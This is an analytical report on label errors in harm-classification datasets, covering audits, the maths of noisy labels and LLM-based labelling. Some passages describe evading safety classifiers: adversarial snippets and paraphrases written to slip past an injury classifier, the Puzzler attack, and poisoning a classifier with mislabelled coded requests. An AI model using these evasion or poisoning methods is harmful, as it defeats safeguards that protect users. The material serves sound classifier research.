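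Checking only the examples where the classifier disagrees with the label saves a lot of reading, but it overstates the error rate. Of the 140 labels checked, 45 (32%) are wrong, while the dataset's true error rate is 5%. The check also misses the five errors where the classifier agrees with the wrong label. In practice it could miss far more than five, because classifiers often learn from the same sources as the datasets they are used to check.

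Suleymanov and colleagues used this approach with CourtGuard, a system in which one language model writes an argument that a reply breaks a written policy, another writes a defence of the reply, and a third gives a verdict. They compared these verdicts with the labels of 1,785 items from eight test sets. Three people then reviewed cases where the verdict and label differed, and the team changed a label only if all three agreed with the verdict. The team changed 22 of 150 labels (14.67%) in the sample from BeaverTails, a dataset of requests and model replies, and 39 of 270 (14.44%) in the sample from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot.

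Requiring unanimity was a sensible precaution, but the reviewers were judging CourtGuard's reasoning, so they knew its answer. This may have anchored them and made them more likely to agree with it.

The paper describes the audit as a review of items that were labeled safe but that CourtGuard had flagged as violations. Such a review could only change labels from safe to harmful, yet the number of harmful labels fell from 817 to 799. After the audit, one version of CourtGuard had 57 fewer misses and 39 fewer false alarms, even though its answers were unchanged. So at least 57 labels must have changed from harmful to safe, and at least 39 from safe to harmful. These minimums add up to about 5% of the 1,785 items, well below the two rates that the paper highlights.

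The direction of the label changes varied by dataset, which can be inferred from the accuracy of another guard model, ShieldGemma. A model that classifies nearly everything as safe gains accuracy when a label changes to safe and loses it when a label changes to harmful. One version of ShieldGemma did this on BeaverTails, where its accuracy rose from 18% to 33%. That 15-point rise is about equal to the share of labels that changed, so almost all of the changes were from harmful to safe. A smaller version's accuracy on ToxicChat rose from 64% to 71%, which implies that about three quarters of the changes there were also from harmful to safe. On HarmBench, a collection of attacks on chatbots, ShieldGemma's accuracy fell from 43% to 36%, so most changes there were from safe to harmful.

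WildGuard's results are partial evidence that the audit corrected labels and did not merely bring them into line with CourtGuard. WildGuard had no part in choosing the items or the new labels, yet its accuracy across all eight sets rose from 84.0% to 87.9%. Its accuracy should have fallen if the new labels had only reflected CourtGuard's quirks. CourtGuard gained more, about five points, which is expected because the audit looked only at items where CourtGuard disagreed with the original labels.

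But agreement between two classifiers doesn't make the old labels errors. The reviewers applied policies from OpenAI and MLCommons, an industry consortium, to every dataset, regardless of the rules its annotators had used. Suleymanov and colleagues themselves say that the changes don't imply a benchmark was wrong. In ToxicChat, for example, some of the chatbot's replies were empty. The original annotators labelled toxic messages and attempts to trick the chatbot. The new labels apply to the reply, and an empty reply can't do harm, so both labels are right.

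*HaloGuard 1.0* describes a review with a more obvious conflict of interest, because the classifier's builders judged its apparent failures themselves. Of 1,420 such cases on English test prompts, they attributed 731 to benchmark errors and 648 to the classifier, and left 41 undecided. They judged 77% of the apparent misses to be benchmark errors, but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. Those percentages imply about 930 misses and 490 false alarms, so around 715 of the 731 supposed benchmark errors were prompts labeled harmful in the benchmark that the builders considered harmless. Examples include "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for a plan for world domination.

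The builders suggest that annotators err on the side of caution, which is plausible for the world domination prompt. However, a difference in policy would produce the same lopsided result even if the annotators had made no mistakes. Suppose HaloGuard's policy allows jokes about men and the benchmark's policy doesn't. A classifier trained on HaloGuard's policy would label such a joke safe. This would count as a miss on the benchmark, but a reviewer applying HaloGuard's policy would agree with the classifier. Reviewers would rarely excuse false alarms in this way, because a more permissive policy seldom forbids what the benchmark allows.

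The review lowered the smaller HaloGuard model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. The builders call the corrected figures conservative because they did not review every failure, but they also reviewed no apparent successes. If a dangerous prompt is mislabeled safe in a benchmark and the classifier also labels it safe, the miss counts as a correct answer, so the true miss rate could be higher than 3.1%, even under HaloGuard's own policy.

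### The figures side by side

| Audit and dataset | What was judged, and by whom | Selection | Result | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chehbouni and colleagues, Helpful and Harmless | 4,200 chosen conversations, by the researchers | Random tenth of the harmless portion | 43.7% harmful, 44.5% failed replies | "Less harmful" turned out harmful |
| Kumar and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 43,452 chosen replies, by GPT-4o-mini | All pairs used | 82.2% unsafe | "Safer" turned out unsafe |
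| Kumar and colleagues, Helpful and Harmless | 49,388 rejected replies, by GPT-4o-mini | All single-exchange pairs | 87.2% safe | "Rejected" turned out safe |
| *Paved with True Intents*, WildGuardMix | 1,275 prompts, by six students | Classifiers were unsure | 27.5% changed | 15.2% to harmful, 12.3% to safe |
| Suleymanov and colleagues, BeaverTails | Sample of 150, contradictions read by three people | Classifier contradicted the label | 14.67% changed | Almost all to safe |
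| Suleymanov and colleagues, ToxicChat | Sample of 270, contradictions read by three people | Classifier contradicted the label | 14.44% changed | About three quarters to safe |
| *HaloGuard 1.0*, English benchmarks | 1,420 failures, by the classifier's builders | The classifier's own failures | 51.5% blamed on the benchmark (77% of misses, 3% of false alarms) | Almost all to safe |

No row in the table gives the share of a whole dataset's labels that are wrong under that dataset's own policy. The only random sample comes from data whose labels were comparisons. For an ordinary harm dataset, the WildGuard team's check of its own labels comes closer to measuring that share, but it doesn't separate errors from honest disagreement.

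The datasets in the table also differ in whether they label too much or too little as harmful. The reviews of BeaverTails, ToxicChat and HaloGuard's benchmarks found mostly over-labelling. The review of HarmBench found mostly under-labelling, and the review of the hard WildGuardMix prompts found similar numbers of both errors. A team can't assume that another dataset's errors lean in the same direction as its own.

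### Where errors gather

An early project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how much harder labelling becomes when someone is trying to fool a classifier. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a classifier to detect story continuations in which a character is injured. They chose injury because people can recognise it fairly easily without special training. Contractors labelled 166,210 snippets based on fan fiction for the first training set, and about 10% were injurious.

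Contractors then wrote snippets to get past the classifier. They could submit a snippet only if they believed it described an injury and the classifier scored it below 0.05. Yet labellers called only 46% of the 1,492 such snippets in the training set injurious. Some of this disagreement may come from how the team assembled the set, but it also makes sense that writers looking for text that barely counts as injurious will often produce text that other people think doesn't count.

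Next, the team had the language model GPT-3 paraphrase these snippets and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless. Labellers judged 21% of the 12,514 paraphrases in the training set to be injurious. If the team had instead assumed that every paraphrase of an injurious snippet was also injurious, about four in five of those labels would have been wrong. Many datasets are built in roughly this way, with a model rewriting a harmful request and the new version keeping the old label.

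Redwood's paraphrases also make HaloGuard's 77% more believable. In both cases, a fairly good classifier disagreed that supposedly harmful items were harmful, and people usually sided with the classifier. HaloGuard's builders had an interest in finding that a high share of apparent misses were benchmark errors, but Redwood's labellers had no obvious reason to favour the classifier.

Disguised requests were also harder to label in the newer audits. In WildGuardMix, 18.7% of the prompts written to trick a model were relabeled from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. In a separate study, Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label replies to various kinds of prompt. All three agreed on every reply to ordinary instructions, but on only 64% of replies to Puzzler, an attack that hints at a harmful request through indirect clues.

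A random sample of an ordinary dataset may contain few disguised harmful requests, which are the ones a safety classifier most needs to get right. The overall label error rate can then be low even if a large share of these requests is mislabelled. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by checking the difficult items more thoroughly. Two contractors checked every adversarial snippet in their final test, and a third broke ties.

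### Slips

A slip is a wrong label on an item whose correct label is clear from the policy. JailJudge, another test set that Suleymanov and colleagues audited, contained a reply that presented cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes. It was labeled "safe", although the policy forbids presenting false information as fact. Slips are also likely when a reply opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous instructions, because a hurried annotator may stop reading after the first sentence. Automatic checks make slips too. In HarmBench, checks that searched for patterns in the text missed some harmful replies in languages other than English.

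One careful person who knows the policy and reads the whole reply is often enough to correct labeling slips. If slips were the only errors in harm datasets, any unread item might contain an error that a reader would have caught, and limits on reading would directly reduce accuracy.

But slips seem to account for a minority of the label errors these audits found. None of the teams counted slips separately, so this is a judgement based on the explanations and examples they give.

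### Unclear and mismatched policies

Most of the large error figures come from using labels to judge something they were not made to measure. A response labeled "safer" than another may still be unsafe, and a toxic message may receive a harmless reply. Combining WildGuard's three labels for each item into a single verdict also loses some information.

Sometimes a dataset has no policy to check its labels against. Anthropic left harm undefined, so one crowdworker might try to provoke a harmful reply about a violent crime, while another might ask what to write in alphabet soup. Other mismatches come from a deliberate choice. Redwood's labellers could answer "Unsure", and the team counted those snippets as injurious because they wanted a cautious classifier. Those labels were correct under Redwood's policy, but a team that reused them without knowing the rule would find harmless snippets marked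 as injurious and might assume the labellers had been careless.

When label errors come from an unclear policy, somebody first has to decide what the label should mean. Rereading every item without that decision is a poor remedy, because a second reader will run into the same problem. Once the meaning is settled, a program can often correct many of the labels, for example by marking all empty replies as safe or by replacing the preference in PKU-SafeRLHF with the dataset's safety label for each reply. A person then needs to reread only the items near the line between the old policy and the new one.

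People have to read some of the data to notice the mismatch, but very little may be enough. If 82.2% of chosen replies are unsafe, a person who reads three at random has a 99% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply. Reading ten pairs would make the pattern hard to miss. In a case like this, the harm comes from reading nothing at all, and even a strict cap on exposure would not have prevented people from finding the problem.

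Mismatches that affect few items are harder to catch. If empty replies made up 2% of a dataset, a person who read ten items would have an 82% chance of seeing none.

### Real disagreement

Some items would get different labels even from careful people who share a policy and have plenty of time. *ModelCitizens* measured this for 6,822 posts, each about one of eight groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. Six annotators from a pool of 828 judged each post, half of them members of the group in question and half of them not. The two halves reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. (The hard WildGuardMix prompts gave the same percentage by coincidence.)

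When members of the group a post was about disagreed with non-members, the non-members usually saw toxicity where members saw none, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, non-members more often missed what members considered toxic.

Chance must explain part of the 27.5%, because each side had only three people, and two panels of three from the same group would also have reached different verdicts on some posts. Agreement among all the annotators was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.30 to 0.47. Still, the ratings of members and non-members differed by more than chance would explain.

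Rereading these posts would not settle who is right. More annotators would give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but a classifier that outputs "harmful" or "safe" still needs a rule for turning divided opinion into one label. *ModelCitizens* treated the group members' verdict as the gold label, so a conflicting label from non-members counts as an error even though nobody misread the post. Under a different rule, different labels in the same data would count as errors.

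Some disagreement goes away when people get more information. The team also had a language model write a comment before and after many of the posts. With these comments added, some verdicts on posts about Muslims, women and Black people changed from harmless to toxic, while verdicts on posts about the other groups more often changed from toxic to harmless. Someone who sees only the post can't recover the context of the conversation, however closely they read. Showing them the conversation may produce a better label, but it also gives them more to read, some of which may be harmful too.

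## How label errors change a trained safety classifier

Most safety classifiers estimate the probability that an item is harmful and flag the item if that probability exceeds a cut-off, often 0.5. Training adjusts these probabilities to match the labels. When some labels are wrong, the classifier learns how likely an item is to be labelled harmful, which can differ from how likely it is to be harmful.

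### A shifted cut-off

Suppose annotators label a share *a* of the harmful items safe and a share *b* of the safe items harmful, and that the errors fall at random within each class. Now take a group of items that look alike to the classifier, and let *p* be the share of them that are truly harmful. An item in this group can get a "harmful" label in two ways. It may be harmful and correctly labelled, which happens with probability (1 − a)p, or it may be safe and wrongly labelled, which happens with probability b(1 − p). The classifier learns the sum of the two:

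learned probability = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

With the gardening forum's error rates, a = 20% and b = 2%, the learned probability is 0.02 + 0.78p, which reaches 0.5 only when p is about 0.62. A developer who sets the cut-off at 0.5 therefore gets a classifier that flags only items with at least about a 62% chance of being harmful. It lets through an item with a 55% chance, which a classifier trained on correct labels would flag.

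Swapping the two rates has the opposite effect. If annotators miss 2% of harmful items and wrongly flag 20% of safe ones, a cut-off of 0.5 acts like 0.38, so the classifier raises more false alarms. If the two rates are equal, the effective cut-off stays at 0.5.

Label errors also narrow the range of probabilities a classifier outputs. With a = 20% and b = 2%, a classifier that has learned its labels perfectly never outputs more than 0.80, even for a blatant threat. If the developer chooses a cut-off of 0.9 to avoid false alarms, the classifier will flag nothing.

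However, as long as a and b add up to less than 100%, an item with a higher p still gets a higher learned probability. The developer can therefore undo the shift by moving the cut-off to 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.41. This requires estimates of a and b, which even a small audit could provide, so an audit could improve the classifier even if it corrects only a handful of training labels.

### What the same errors do to a test score

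Take 100,000 items, 5% of them truly harmful, with the same error rates.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truly harmful | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Truly safe | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| Total | 5,900 | 94,100 | 100,000 |

Only 2.9% of all labels are wrong, but 32% of the "harmful" labels are wrong (1,900 of 5,900). Safe items outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so mislabeling just 2% of the safe items produces many false "harmful" labels.

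A perfect classifier would look mediocre if a team tested it against these labels. It would flag all 5,000 truly harmful items, but only 4,000 of those are labeled "harmful", so its measured precision would be 80%. Its measured recall would be 68%, because 5,900 items are labeled "harmful" and it would flag only 4,000 of them. A classifier that reproduced every label error would score 100% on both measures, even though it would miss a fifth of the truly harmful items and 32% of its flags would be false alarms.

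Noisy test labels can therefore make a classifier look worse or better than it is. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) warns that a model trained on noisy labels can become too complex, and that its score against noisy labels then substantially overstates its accuracy on clean data.

Test errors matter less when a developer only wants to know which of two classifiers is better, provided the errors are random and equally common in both classes. If each label has a probability η of being wrong, the measured error rate follows a formula that Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls central to the study of random noise:

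measured error rate = η + (1 − 2η) × true error rate

When η is 10%, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 10% appear to have error rates of 14% and 18%. The better classifier still appears better, but the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4.

When label error rates differ between harmful and safe items, the worse classifier can appear more accurate. Suppose classifier A misses 1,000 of the 5,000 harmful items and raises no false alarms, while classifier B misses nothing and raises 700 false alarms. B makes fewer mistakes, and for most safety purposes its mistakes are also less serious. A perfect classifier would disagree with 2,900 of the labels in the table. Each miss adds 0.6 disagreements on average, because 80% of harmful items are labeled "harmful", where a miss adds a disagreement, and 20% are labeled "safe", where a miss removes one. By the same reasoning, each false alarm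 adds 0.96. A therefore appears to make 3,500 mistakes and B about 3,570, so A looks more accurate. B still has the higher F1 score, 0.69 to 0.65, which is one reason not to rely on accuracy when harmful items are rare.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Random errors partly average out because most labels on similar items are still correct, but the classifier needs more examples to learn the pattern. According to a theorem that Diochnos presents, the number of examples that guarantees a good result grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate. Compared with error-free labels, that number is about 1.6 times as large at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

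Diochnos also describes Massart noise, in which the error rate varies from item to item, for instance because some items are harder to label, but always stays below one half. Most labels on any kind of item are then still correct, so a classifier with enough data can learn the right answer.

Systematic errors break this condition. In the example above, 1,900 safe items have a "harmful" label. If these errors are random, about 98% of safe questions of any given kind still have the right label. But suppose a keyword rule caused all 1,900 errors by mislabeling every question in the dataset about how to kill a frozen program. Then b is still 2% overall but 100% for these questions, so the classifier learns that they are harmful. Collecting more data with the same keyword rule would only make the classifier more confident in this error.

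Real label errors can be very one-sided. *Protect* used a language model to re-judge 48,218 texts, mostly from public datasets, and the model changed 9,738 labels from harmful to safe but only 341 from safe to harmful. If the new labels are right, the dataset's final counts imply that the old labels marked about 2% of harmful texts as safe (a) and 36% of safe texts as harmful (b). A classifier trained on the old labels would then flag far too much, because a cut-off of 0.5 would act like a cut-off of about 0.23. This calculation treats the errors as random within each class, but many of them came from keywords, so the false alarms would probably be concentrated among harmless texts that contain those words.

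Deliberate label errors can do more damage than accidental ones, even when there are fewer of them. Suppose 5% of all items belong to one unusual kind, such as requests written in a code. An attacker adds enough wrongly labelled items of this kind to match the number of correctly labelled ones. Both labels are then equally common for these items, so the classifier can't learn from them which label is right. The added items make up about 4.8% of the training set, and Diochnos shows that no learning method can then guarantee an error rate below 5%. Inspectors would miss the attack if none of them read coded requests.

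### The Docta study

In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (2023), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried to find and correct label errors in harm datasets without having people read the data. The study, published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is now mainly of historical interest because most of its experiments use BERT and GPT-2, small language models from 2018 and 2019.

The team's tool, Docta, assumes that texts with similar meanings have the same true label. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the two other texts with the most similar embeddings. If every label were correct, the three labels would always match. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, all three would match only about 73% of the time. Docta counts how often each combination of three labels occurs and calculates the error rates that best explain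 the counts. It then ranks the items in each class by how poorly their labels fit those of their neighbours and changes the worst-fitting labels, up to the estimated number of errors.

The assumption is doubtful for safety data. A refusal and a dangerous answer to the same request share a topic and many words, so they may be neighbours despite having different correct labels.

Zhu and colleagues applied Docta to 11 datasets. Seven come from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million online comments with separate labels for threats, insults and so on. The other four contain conversations with chatbots. Docta identified between 2.2% and 15.1% of the labels as wrong, with an average of 6.2%. The table shows BERT's results before and after the changes, as F1 for the comments and accuracy for the conversations.

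| Dataset | Labels changed | Score on each classifier's own kind of label | Score on consensus labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments, toxicity | 4.8% | 69.8 → 73.5 | 72.5 → 74.3 |
| Comments, severe toxicity | 5.4% | 7.9 → 46.5 | 8.3 → 26.5 |
| Comments, obscenity | 2.2% | 53.2 → 50.9 | 54.4 → 55.5 |
| Comments, threats | 4.0% | 34.2 → 60.8 | 37.6 → 51.0 |
| BeaverTails | 7.0% | 88.4 → 92.1 | 91.6 → 92.1 |
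| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.5% | 86.0 → 91.4 | 90.2 → 91.3 |
| Anthropic, harmless portion | 15.1% | 49.7 → 68.8 | 48.0 → 63.2 |
| Anthropic, red-teaming | 12.4% | 79.3 → 82.1 | 82.1 → 82.9 |

For the third column, the team tested each classifier against the same type of labels it was trained on, either the original labels or Docta's. Docta makes labels agree with their neighbours, which also makes them easier to predict, so a score can rise even if the classifier is no better at detecting harm.

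The consensus test scores both classifiers against the same labels, because it includes only items whose original label Docta did not change. But this excludes the disputed items, which are probably among the hardest. The gain shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.4 on BeaverTails and from 5.3 to 1.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but remains large for severe toxicity and threats.

Zhu and colleagues introduced some of the errors themselves. Anthropic's red-teaming dataset has one harmfulness rating per conversation, but they split the conversations into single turns and gave each turn the whole conversation's label. In one turn labelled "harmful", the user asks for help with a plan and the chatbot asks what kind of help. In the pairs from Anthropic's harmless portion, they labelled the preferred conversation harmless and the other one harmful, even if both were harmful. Docta estimated that the resulting labels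 were no more accurate than coin flips. Without these two datasets, the average share of labels detected as errors falls from 6.2% to 4.5%.

Some of the apparent errors in Civil Comments may be disagreements between annotators. The team counted a comment as a threat if at least a tenth of its annotators did, so a comment could be labeled a threat even if nine out of ten annotators saw none.

People rechecked 2,000 comments for toxicity, providing a test that doesn't depend on Docta's labels. BERT's F1 on these comments rose from 47.3 to 53.9 after cleaning, and GPT-2's rose from 41.3 to 55.2. However, half of the 2,000 came from comments Docta had flagged, which make up about 5% of the dataset, so the gain on ordinary comments could be much smaller.

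The recheck also casts doubt on Docta's changes. Reviewers agreed with 415 of the 1,000 changes they checked, and they found 189 errors among 1,000 comments that Docta had not flagged. The team reports that Docta detected 69% of these 604 errors, but this figure depends on sampling equal numbers of changed and unflagged comments. If we weight the two groups by their real shares of the dataset, the detection rate falls to about 10%.

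That weighting also implies that about 20% of the original labels were wrong, whereas the team found an error rate of 9% in another check, which used a random sample of 200 comments. In that check, a person decided each label after reading explanations from ChatGPT, which may have influenced the decision. The reviewers in the two checks probably also had different standards for borderline comments.

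The classifiers' improvement is surprising if most of the label changes were wrong. The shifted cut-off might explain it. Of the 1,000 changes that reviewers examined, 903 were from non-toxic to toxic. Across the whole dataset, changes in this proportion would raise the share of toxic labels from 14% to about 18%, which would make a classifier more likely to flag text as toxic. If so, developers could have achieved part of the gain by lowering the original classifier's cut-off, but the team did not test this.

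Docta may be more useful for choosing which comments people should read than for changing labels automatically. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reviewers who read only the comments Docta marks for relabeling as toxic would do 91% less reading than reviewers who find the same number of missed toxic comments by reading at random. The estimate assumes that 3% of all comments are toxic but labeled non-toxic.

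### Guard models trained on noisy labels

Newer experiments suggest that random label errors do little damage to guard models. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a small guard model on 127,465 labelled examples after flipping some of the labels at random. The model's average F1 on public benchmarks fell from 83.0 with no labels flipped to 82.2 with 10% flipped, 81.5 with 20% and 80.6 with 30%. Another small model, T5, lost almost twice as much.

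Na also trained the guard model on a quarter of the data without flipping any labels, and its F1 was 81.4. Flipping a fifth of the labels therefore lowered F1 about as much as removing three quarters of the examples. The loss is smaller than that comparison suggests, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the first quarter. Large datasets can tolerate many random errors for the same reason.

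These results are a poor guide to errors that mostly go in one direction. Na flipped harmful and safe labels at the same rate, which, by the formula, leaves a cut-off of 0.5 unchanged. The flips also didn't depend on the items' wording, so the model couldn't learn a false rule from them. F1 at a normal cut-off may not reflect damage at stricter ones. When Na allowed the model to flag only 1% of safe items, it caught 45% of harmful ones even without flipped labels. He does not report how flipped labels change that figure.

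Larger models are not necessarily more robust. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), three language models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced accuracy by 0.6 points for GPT-2, 3.7 for Qwen2 and 2.5 for Llama 2. With 40% flipped, the losses were 16, 37 and 9 points, which left Qwen2 little better than guessing. These figures are only rough, since Llama 2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none. The theory predicts the sharp decline near 40%, because the amount of data needed grows quickly there.

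The same paper cites earlier research in which BERT handled artificial random errors well but did substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the item. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) notes that robust models tolerate errors spread evenly across classes, whereas class-dependent errors at a 20% rate can reduce test accuracy by up to about 20%. Neither result comes from safety data, but keyword errors and missed harm are both of the more damaging, non-random kind.

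The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) acknowledges that the Qwen team's 1.19 million training examples contained annotation errors. The team split the data in half and used models trained on each half to correct the labels of the other, which raised F1 by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points. The remaining errors may have done little harm, or the models may have learned the same systematic errors from both halves and so been unable to correct them.

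The Qwen team also found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made a guard model more permissive, so that it called some borderline unsafe items safe. A later passage in their report says the opposite, apparently by mistake. Labeling harmful items "safe" shifts the balance in a similar way, since each error removes one harmful example and adds a safe one.

Deleting suspicious examples is another option. *SafeLens* (2026), which describes a guard model for video, filtered out training examples that seemed to be making the model worse, including a video labelled as sexual that showed nothing sexual. The paper acknowledges that the filter may also discard correctly labelled videos. If those are mostly unusual examples of harm, the dataset will look cleaner while the classifier gets worse at detecting rare harms.

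### Does more human inspection produce a better classifier?

No experiment seems to have varied how much of a harm dataset people inspect and then compared the resulting classifiers. The link between limited inspection and worse classifiers is therefore inferred from evidence that people find errors when they look and that some errors damage classifiers. A direct test would have people correct 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the labels in one dataset, train a classifier on each version, and test them all on the same gold labels.

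The experiment that relabelled hard WildGuardMix prompts came close to measuring how the amount of human inspection affects a classifier, but it compared only no re-inspection with complete re-inspection. The relabelling improved the classifier slightly. Two other experiments varied how many labels came from people rather than how many labels people checked.

The older study, *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021), kept the human labels for 46,232 Civil Comments and labeled another 878,620 with a model that agreed with people 95% of the time. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one. Training on the human labels alone and training on all the labels mixed together both gave an AUC of 94.2% to 94.3%. Training on all the labels and then again on the human labels raised the AUC to 94.9%.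 But every method that used the model's labels made the classifier slightly more biased against harmless comments that mentioned groups such as religious or ethnic minorities.

In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) varied the number of human labels more systematically. They trained BERT on one hate speech dataset and adapted it to another, using labels from the language model Llama 3, human labels, or both. The datasets already had human labels, which the researchers revealed in batches, so nobody read anything new for the experiment. The table gives the average AUC over six pairs of datasets, with the human-labelled items chosen at random.

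| Human labels | With Llama 3's confident labels | Human labels only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| 200 | 0.865 | 0.765 |
| 1,000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| 2,000 | 0.899 | 0.891 |

The first 200 human labels made almost no difference to a classifier that already had Llama 3's labels, while 2,000 added about four points. Those 2,000 labels were a large share of the data, since each dataset had only 2,671 to 5,000 items for adaptation. We can't tell whether 2,000 human labels would help as much in a dataset of a million items.

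The researchers kept only Llama 3's high-confidence labels, but by the datasets' standards, 7.3%, 24.2% and 35.2% of those labels were wrong on the three datasets. On HateXplain, which had the highest error rate, 99% of the errors were harmless posts labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on those labels still had an AUC of about 0.85. This fits the formula, because one-sided errors can move the cut-off a long way while leaving most items in the right order, and AUC measures only the order. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same classifier might have flagged far too many harmless posts.

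Some of these "errors" may also be differences in policy. The Davidson dataset labels hate speech and offensive language separately, but the researchers needed a single hate class. They included tweets with a majority label of "offensive" if at least one annotator had called them hate speech. These tweets make up about 70% of the hate class. Human labels may therefore help partly by teaching the classifier the researchers' definition of hate speech, as well as by correcting mistakes.

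The gains did not always carry over to new data. On the official test set of HatEval, a dataset of tweets about women and immigrants, Shubeli and colleagues found that classifiers with 2,000 human labels had an AUC of 0.66 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 for Llama 3 on its own. Tweets with certain hashtags are labeled as hate speech at different rates in HatEval's training and test sets. The classifiers may have learned to rely on those hashtags, and more human labels from the same training set would probably have strengthened that reliance.

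## Letting a language model label the data

A language model can take over from human readers by filtering a large pool of text and passing on only the relevant items, by assigning the labels, or by generating the examples from a written policy.

### The case for each use

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the study of hate speech on TikTok, a language model filtered 277,902 comments by topic in about half an hour, for about $6 of computing. It discarded 91% of them, which spared annotators about 250,000 off-topic comments. Filtering reduces annotators' distress less than it reduces their workload, because a good filter discards mostly harmless items. People who read what remains see more hostility per hour than they would in the raw pool.

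Researchers favour model labelling for its speed as well as its cost. Kath and colleagues argue that human moderators can't produce training data fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech, whereas a model can label new material without weeks of manual work. They cite a study of media bias in which three models voted on 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as those trained on experts' labels. The TikTok team adds that model labelling exposes no workers to psychological harm, helps in languages with few qualified annotators, and lets a team revise its guidelines quickly.

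Generating examples from a policy also removes the need to find harmful text. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, argue that developers can respond to a new threat by editing the policy and generating fresh data. *HaloGuard 1.0* adds that collected datasets reflect the labelling policy of whoever built them, while generated examples follow the developer's own. Collected datasets also often lack harmless requests that use the same words as harmful ones, and a generator can supply these.

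### The TikTok study

The TikTok team wanted a classifier to detect hostility towards immigrants in comments on the official accounts of six German political parties. The hard part is separating hostility towards people from criticism of immigration policy. Llama 3.3 filtered the comments, leaving 25,974 about immigration. Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the openly available Qwen3.5, each labelled these comments.

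Six crowdworkers split the labelling of 5,000 of the same comments. Three to six of them labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the majority label became the gold label. One worker labelled each of the other 3,800, which served as training data. An expert who labelled 120 of the gold comments without seeing the crowd's labels agreed with the gold label on 88% of them.

The team then trained four small language models, called encoders, on each set of labels and tested them on gold comments held back from training. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hostile and non-hostile comments, over ten training runs.

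| Training labels | Labelling cost | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base | german-bert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,800 from people | $316 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.718 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | $73 on rented hardware | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 | 0.739 |

The headline comparison, 0.771 against 0.726, comes from the encoder where GPT-5.2's labels had the largest advantage. Averaged over all four encoders, training on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels scored 0.019 higher than training on the human labels, though the human labels gave better results on german-bert. Qwen3.5's labels worked about as well as the human ones. When GPT-5.2 and people each supplied 3,800 labels, GPT-5.2's were clearly better only on ModernGBERT.

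A label from GPT-5.2 was therefore about as useful as one from a single crowdworker, and the team could afford many more of them. A single crowdworker is not a very high standard, because a training label depended partly on who happened to read the comment. In the main round, one of the six called 37% of comments hostile and another called 16% hostile. Having several people read each training comment would probably have produced better human labels, but it would have cost more and increased readers' exposure to harmful text.

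The cost gap is also smaller than the study reports. The researchers divided their $416 bill by 5,000 comments, although several people read each gold comment. If we divide it by the 8,150 individual readings instead, the 3,800 training labels cost about $194, and GPT-5.2's full set is about seven times cheaper rather than the reported eleven.

Having a model label all the training comments would have removed less than half of the human reading in this study. The training comments took 3,800 readings. The gold comments took 4,350, and the researchers conclude that people should still label those. The reduction would be much larger for a team that had planned to label the whole pool by hand.

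The team also tried to get more out of each human label by using the classifier to select which comments people read, for instance those with the least certain predictions. None of the four methods reliably beat random selection. They suspect the filter had already done most of the useful selection.

### Two questions instead of one

The good results depended on how the team asked for a label. In an early trial, ten crowdworkers answered a single question, whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was very low (kappa 0.175). The team then asked whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. Average kappa between pairs of annotators rose to between 0.44 and 0.49, though these were different annotators and the team had dismissed one whose answers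 rarely matched the others'.

GPT-5.2 also benefited from being asked two questions instead of one. On the 5,000 comments that people had also read, it called 40% hostile when asked one question and 28% when asked two, while people called 23% hostile. Its agreement with the gold labels rose from 77% to 84%.

The researchers think that a single question lets the model label a comment "anti-immigrant" just because it mentions immigration and sounds angry. The comment "Billions for asylum housing, and the government freezes my pension" mentions asylum and is angry, but the anger is at the government. The second question makes the model consider whom the comment attacks. On comments about welfare and economic competition, the share that GPT-5.2 called hostile fell from 62% to 34%, almost exactly the human rate.

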